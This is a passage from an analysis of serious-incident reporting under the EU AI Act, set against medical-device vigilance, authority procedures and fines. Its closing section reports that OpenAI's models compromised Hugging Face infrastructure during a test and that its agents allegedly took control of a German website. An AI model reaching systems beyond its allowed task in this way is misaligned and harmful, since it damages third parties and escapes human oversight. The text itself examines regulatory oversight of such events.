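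The employer cannot tell whether the infringement is widespread, because it sees only its own applicants. Suppose the provider checks its other customers and finds on 10 March that the tool also rejects women in two more countries. The two-day deadline runs from awareness of "that incident", so it could start with the employer's message on 4 March or the wider discovery on 10 March. The later date makes more sense, since the provider did not know before then that the shorter deadline applied. The draft does not discuss this problem, but it recommends an initial report when it is not yet clear whether an infrastructure disruption is irreversible. A provider with customers in several countries could sensibly do the same here.

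### What medical device makers report

The deadlines in Article 73 resemble those in Article 87 of the Medical Device Regulation, but the device rules cover events that the AI Act leaves out. The table uses the device rules as adopted in 2017. Lawmakers were working on a revision in May 2026 (MedTech Europe, 2026).

| | AI Act | Medical Device Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Harms | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible infrastructure disruption; infringement of rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | Death; serious deterioration in health; serious public health threat |
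| Events that might have caused harm | No | Yes |
| Use errors | Foreseeable misuse counts, unexpected user errors do not (draft guidance) | Errors due to the device's ergonomic features count |
| General deadline | 15 days | 15 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days, also for an unanticipated serious deterioration in health |
| Shortest deadline | 2 days, for infrastructure disruption or widespread infringement | 2 days, for a serious public health threat |
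| Unsure whether the event is reportable | No specific rule | Manufacturer must report anyway |

Under the AI Act, an event becomes a serious incident only once one of the four harms has occurred. An infringement of rights is itself a harm, even if nobody is injured or loses money. Article 2(65) of the Medical Device Regulation also covers incidents that "might have led or might lead" to death or serious harm. If an infusion pump starts to deliver ten times the right dose and a nurse stops it in time, the manufacturer may have to report the event under that regulation although the patient is unharmed.

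Suppose a recruiter notices that a hiring tool has put every woman at the bottom of its list, and discards the list before rejecting anyone. The provider probably has no serious incident to report. It may have to notify the authority of a risk under Article 20(2), but that duty has no deadline in days. Even if recruiters at 50 companies catch the same fault, the authority may receive no incident report, so the human oversight that protects applicants also makes it harder to see how often the tool fails.

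A similar gap exists in the separate rules for general-purpose AI models. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* noted that no deadline clearly applies when a model behaves in unintended ways but causes no demonstrable harm.

Requiring reports of near misses could lead to many false alarms. Device manufacturers have complained about false alarms from suspected incidents in which nobody was harmed, and AI systems make minor errors all the time. Article 88 of the Medical Device Regulation takes a more limited approach. It requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of certain incidents, even if none of them was serious. A similar rule for AI could require the hiring tool's provider to report a sharp rise in the number of lists that recruiters discard for bias, without reporting each list.

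## Where a report goes and what the authority does with it

The provider must report to the market surveillance authority of each Member State where the serious incident occurred. If a hiring tool rejects women in Spain, Italy and Austria, the provider must inform three authorities, because Article 73 creates no lead authority and no shared portal. Under the European Commission's draft guidance, a provider that does not know where the harm happened reports to the authority where the deployer has its place of business. If a Spanish company recruits in Portugal, the report may therefore reach only the Spanish authority.

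### Investigating without destroying the evidence

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Under Article 73(6), it must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Commission interprets "alters" broadly, to include updating the software involved in the incident, overwriting training data, disabling monitoring tools and modifying log files.

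The provider can still correct a non-compliant system immediately, as Article 20(1) requires, because it must inform the authorities first but doesn't need their permission. It can report and install a fix on the same day. The fix could erase the fault that the authority needs to examine, so the provider should first save a copy of the model, its settings and its logs. A hiring tool that retrains every night on recruiters' choices is harder to preserve, because it changes without anyone deciding to alter it. Its provider should pause the retraining as soon as it learns of the incident.

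Under the draft, providers should also answer the authorities within 24 hours. The draft's sentence on when providers should contact notified bodies breaks off after the word "if".

### Seven days to act

Under Article 73(8), the authority must take "appropriate measures" within seven days of receiving the report. The Act refers to Article 19 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 for these measures, which covers products posing a serious risk. Authorities must ban such products, or have them withdrawn or recalled if nothing else removes the risk. They must base the decision on a risk assessment.

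The seven days start with the notification, even if it is an incomplete first report, and the Act sets no deadline for the complete report. If a provider learns of a widespread infringement on 4 March and sends a brief first report on 6 March, the authority must act by 13 March, possibly before anyone knows why the tool rejects women.

Within a week, the authority can put temporary protection in place but usually can't find the cause. It could demand the logs and test the tool with pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex. If the tool scores the women lower, the authority has grounds to order the provider to switch off the ranking function. Source code takes longer to obtain, because Article 74(13) allows access only if testing and the provider's documents have proved insufficient.

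Article 79 of the AI Act sets out a slower procedure, in which the authority evaluates the system and can give the company up to 15 working days to correct it. The two procedures are compatible if "appropriate measures" can be provisional, or can consist of a reasoned decision that there is no serious risk. Otherwise, authorities would have to recall systems on little evidence or miss the seven-day deadline. The draft guidance repeats that deadline and tells providers to send an incomplete first report where necessary, but it does not explain what the authority should do within seven days of receiving one.

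### Equality bodies and product-safety alerts

If the incident is an infringement of rights, the authority must inform the national bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as the equality body. Article 73(7) sets no deadline for this. Since the Omnibus, a body that wants AI Act documents must request them from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the provider or deployer where necessary. According to recital 36, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, these bodies keep any power under other laws to ask companies directly. An equality body that still cannot tell whether discrimination occurred can ask the authority to organise a test of the system.

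Under Article 73(11), national authorities must also notify the Commission immediately of every serious incident, even if they have taken no action. They must follow Article 20 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, which uses Safety Gate (formerly RAPEX), the EU's rapid alert system for dangerous products. The General Product Safety Regulation extends the Safety Gate rules to products under Article 20.

Safety Gate works well for a phone charger that gives electric shocks, because inspectors in other countries can look for the same model in shops. The same hiring tool, however, may treat women fairly at one company and unfairly at another, because its bias may depend on the software version, the employer's settings or the past decisions used to train it. Article 79(1) counts a threat to fundamental rights as a product risk, so the difficulty of issuing alerts about such tools is mainly practical.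 A useful alert would need to include the version, the settings, the group affected and the selection rates.

Alerts under Article 20 also normally follow a measure that an authority has taken or plans to take, whereas Article 73(11) covers incidents that nobody has yet verified. The Commission would need to distinguish between the two, especially before publishing a provider's name. Its draft guidance describes its own role in a single note: "Inform/Establish other market authorities – Alert System".

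Another EU database may suit discrimination cases better. Article 34 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 (European Union, 2024, consolidated text) requires authorities to record test reports, measures and corrective action after an in-depth product check. They may add other information they consider useful, which could include the results of a bias test. However, the mandatory entries include injuries but not infringements of rights, and authorities need not record anything if they never complete an in-depth check.

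### Reports to the AI Office

If a US company sells a hiring tool built on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office supervises the company under Article 75(1). Under Article 75(1a), the company therefore reports serious incidents to the AI Office instead of the national authorities. The deadlines and the duty to investigate stay the same.

The AI Office must "promptly transmit the relevant information" to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If the representative is in Ireland and the tool rejects women in Spain, the Irish authority receives the information. The text contains no duty to inform the Spanish market surveillance authority.

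Other rules narrow this gap without closing it:

- Article 73(7) applies to the AI Office with the necessary adaptations, so it should inform the Spanish equality body of a rights infringement.
- A Spanish employer outside the provider's corporate group remains under Spanish supervision and must inform the Spanish authority if it identifies the incident itself.
- The AI Office must notify the Spanish authority before it restricts or withdraws the tool in Spain, but by then it has already investigated.

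The Spanish authority can ask the AI Office to look into a suspected breach, and the AI Office must say within four months whether it will act. But the request must give the facts and the reasons for suspicion, which the authority may not have if nobody has told it about the incident. The AI Office could solve most of this problem by copying each report to the countries where the harm occurred, and its general duty to consult national authorities gives it a basis for doing so.

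### Fines for failing to report

The maximum fine depends on who fails to report and who supervises them.

| Who fails to report | Provision | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Provider under a national authority | Article 99(1), possibly 99(4) | Set by national law, or €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover if 99(4) applies |
| Deployer | Article 99(4) | €15 million or 3% |
| Provider under the AI Office | Article 75c(4) | €15 million or 3% |
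| Provider of a general-purpose model | Article 101 | €15 million or 3% |

Article 99 caps the fine at the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones, so a hiring-software firm with a turnover of €10 million would risk at most €300,000.

The first row is uncertain because Article 99(4), in the European Union's *Chapter XII*, does not list Article 73. Its list begins with the provider's obligations under Article 16, which include having a quality management system with procedures for reporting incidents. A provider without such procedures clearly risks the €15 million fine. A provider that has them but conceals one incident could argue that only the penalties in national law apply. The authority could answer that a quality management system must ensure compliance with the Act, and that this provider's system failed to do so.

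Deployers have no such argument, because Article 99(4) lists their obligations under Article 26, including the duty to pass on serious incidents. The employer's exposure to fines is therefore clearer than the software company's, even though the software company has the main duty to report. The Omnibus avoided this problem for the AI Office by letting it fine a provider for infringing any applicable provision, "including those not listed in Article 99(4)". The AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that ignores a binding request for information.

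### When another law already requires a report

Under Article 73(9) of the AI Act, providers of Annex III systems who are subject to equivalent reporting rules in other EU laws must report only infringements of fundamental rights. The European Commission applies this to critical infrastructure, where EU resilience and cybersecurity laws require operators to send a first report within 24 hours, and to financial firms covered by the Digital Operational Resilience Act. A power company whose AI system causes an irreversible failure would report the failure under the resilience and cybersecurity laws. It would report under the AI Act if the system cut power mainly to poor districts, which the Commission gives as an example of a rights infringement.

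The Commission's draft goes further than Article 73(9) allows. The article applies only where the *provider* is subject to equivalent rules, but the draft exempts whole sectors. An independent software company that sells a control system to a power company may have no reporting duty under the infrastructure laws, so under the Act's wording it should report a failure of that system under Article 73. Elsewhere in the draft, the Commission tells providers to treat certain disruptions reported by their customers as serious incidents, which would make little sense if the whole sector were exempt.

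### A fatal diagnostic error under both laws

For medical devices, Article 73(10) limits AI Act reports to infringements of rights, without requiring the device rules to be equivalent. The report goes to an authority the Member State has chosen for this purpose. In many countries this may be the device authority, which by default also supervises AI in medical devices.

Suppose software that examines photographs of moles rates a melanoma as harmless, the doctor relies on it, and the patient dies. The hospital tells the manufacturer on 1 June. Under the Medical Device Regulation, the manufacturer must report the death by 11 June. Under the AI Act, it has nothing to report yet, although a person's death is the first harm listed in the Act's definition of a serious incident.

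The manufacturer then looks at its wider results and finds on 20 June that the software misses 30% of melanomas on dark skin but only 10% on light skin. This could breach EU law against racial discrimination, which covers healthcare. If so, the manufacturer must also report under the AI Act by 5 July, or by 22 June if the infringement is widespread. The authority that receives this report must inform the equality body, which might not hear about the first report.

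The second report depends on the manufacturer comparing groups of patients, because a single death does not reveal a pattern. The draft guidance only restates Article 73(10) here and leaves the space for an example empty.

The Commission's December 2025 proposal to revise the device rules would remove the second report by moving medical devices to Section B of Annex I, where Article 73 does not apply. The device authority would still hear about the death and perhaps the missed melanomas, but nobody would have to report them as discrimination unless the device rules gained a similar duty. The proposal would also extend the general deadline for device reports from 15 to 30 days, but keep the 10-day deadline for deaths. The July 2026 Omnibus kept devices in Section A, so the split described here remains the law unless lawmakers adopt the move to Section B.

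### What device authorities do next

The device rules are more detailed than the AI Act about what follows a report. Under Article 89 of the Medical Device Regulation, the national authority evaluates the incident, if possible together with the manufacturer and, where relevant, the notified body. The article sets no seven-day limit. If the manufacturer corrects devices already in use, it sends hospitals a field safety notice explaining the problem and what they should do. The manufacturer must also give the authority a final report with its conclusions.

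When similar incidents raise concern in several countries, the authorities coordinate their assessments. The authority in the manufacturer's home country normally leads. The three authorities with reports about the hiring tool would have to arrange such coordination themselves, perhaps through the market surveillance subgroup of the European Artificial Intelligence Board.

For trend reports under Article 88, the manufacturer must explain in its surveillance plan how it will detect a significant increase in non-serious incidents. For example, if the mole software normally produces 20 unusable results per 100,000 photographs each quarter and then produces 35, chance alone would produce that many in fewer than one quarter in 500. The manufacturer would have to report the increase if it could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks. Article 90 requires the Commission and Member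 States to monitor the combined data for patterns that a single manufacturer or country might miss.

Eudamed, the EU database for medical devices, is supposed to receive these serious incident reports and, under Article 92, automatically forward each one to the authority where the incident occurred and to the notified body. Four of its modules became mandatory on 28 May 2026, nine years after lawmakers adopted the Regulation. The vigilance module was not among them, so manufacturers can keep using national channels until it becomes mandatory. The AI Act does not provide for a comparable database in its reporting system, so authorities may wait a long time for combined figures.

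### How complete device reports are

The most detailed evidence on reporting comes from the United States, whose rules differ from the EU's. In 1986 the US General Accounting Office, in *Medical Devices: Early Warning of Problems Is Hampered by Severe Underreporting*, found that less than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The study dates from before US hospitals had to report such problems, but it is still relevant to the AI Act because AI providers also depend on their customers to notice problems and pass them on.

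Manufacturers can report late even when they know about an incident. Everhart, Karaca-Mandic, Redberg and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration*, examined about 4.4 million reports from 2019 to 2022. The FDA received 71% within the usual 30-day limit and 9% more than six months after the manufacturer learned of the event. Many of the remaining reports had missing or invalid dates. If established device makers miss a 30-day limit this often, AI providers new to incident reporting will probably struggle to meet a two-day limit.

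*More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang, Coiera and colleagues, 2023) analysed 266 safety events involving AI medical devices that were reported to the FDA between 2015 and 2021. Only 16% involved harm, while 66% were hazards that could have caused it. Most of these events would therefore never reach an authority under the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which requires harm. Problems with the data fed into the device contributed to 82% of events. User errors accounted for only 7% but were about four times as likely to cause harm as device faults. The EU draft guidance leaves out unexpected user errors, so it would exclude some of these cases. The study cannot show how often AI devices fail, since it counts only reported events and not how often doctors used the devices.

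### A separate channel for general-purpose models

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", report serious incidents under Article 55 instead of Article 73. They must inform the AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities "without undue delay". The Act doesn't specify a number of days, but a voluntary code of practice sets limits of two to 15 days. The duty applies even if nobody uses the model in a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Article 101* (2026) allows the Commission to fine these providers.

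OpenAI has already used this channel. In July 2026, during an internal test, its models compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed this to the AI Office, and argues that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. In September a Commission spokesperson confirmed receiving an incident report from OpenAI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), an article about an earlier incident in which OpenAI's agents allegedly took control of a German website.

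Euractiv revealed in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) that OpenAI had not formally reported another incident, known as RubyGems. The AI Office knew about it anyway and was in contact with the company. Euractiv noted that the law is unclear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it. By October the AI Office was investigating both OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these cases.

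*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The Commission still had to ask for a count, which suggests that the reports had not given it complete information. These incidents made headlines worldwide. A biased hiring tool is unlikely to attract such attention, so a national authority would be less likely to notice a missing report.
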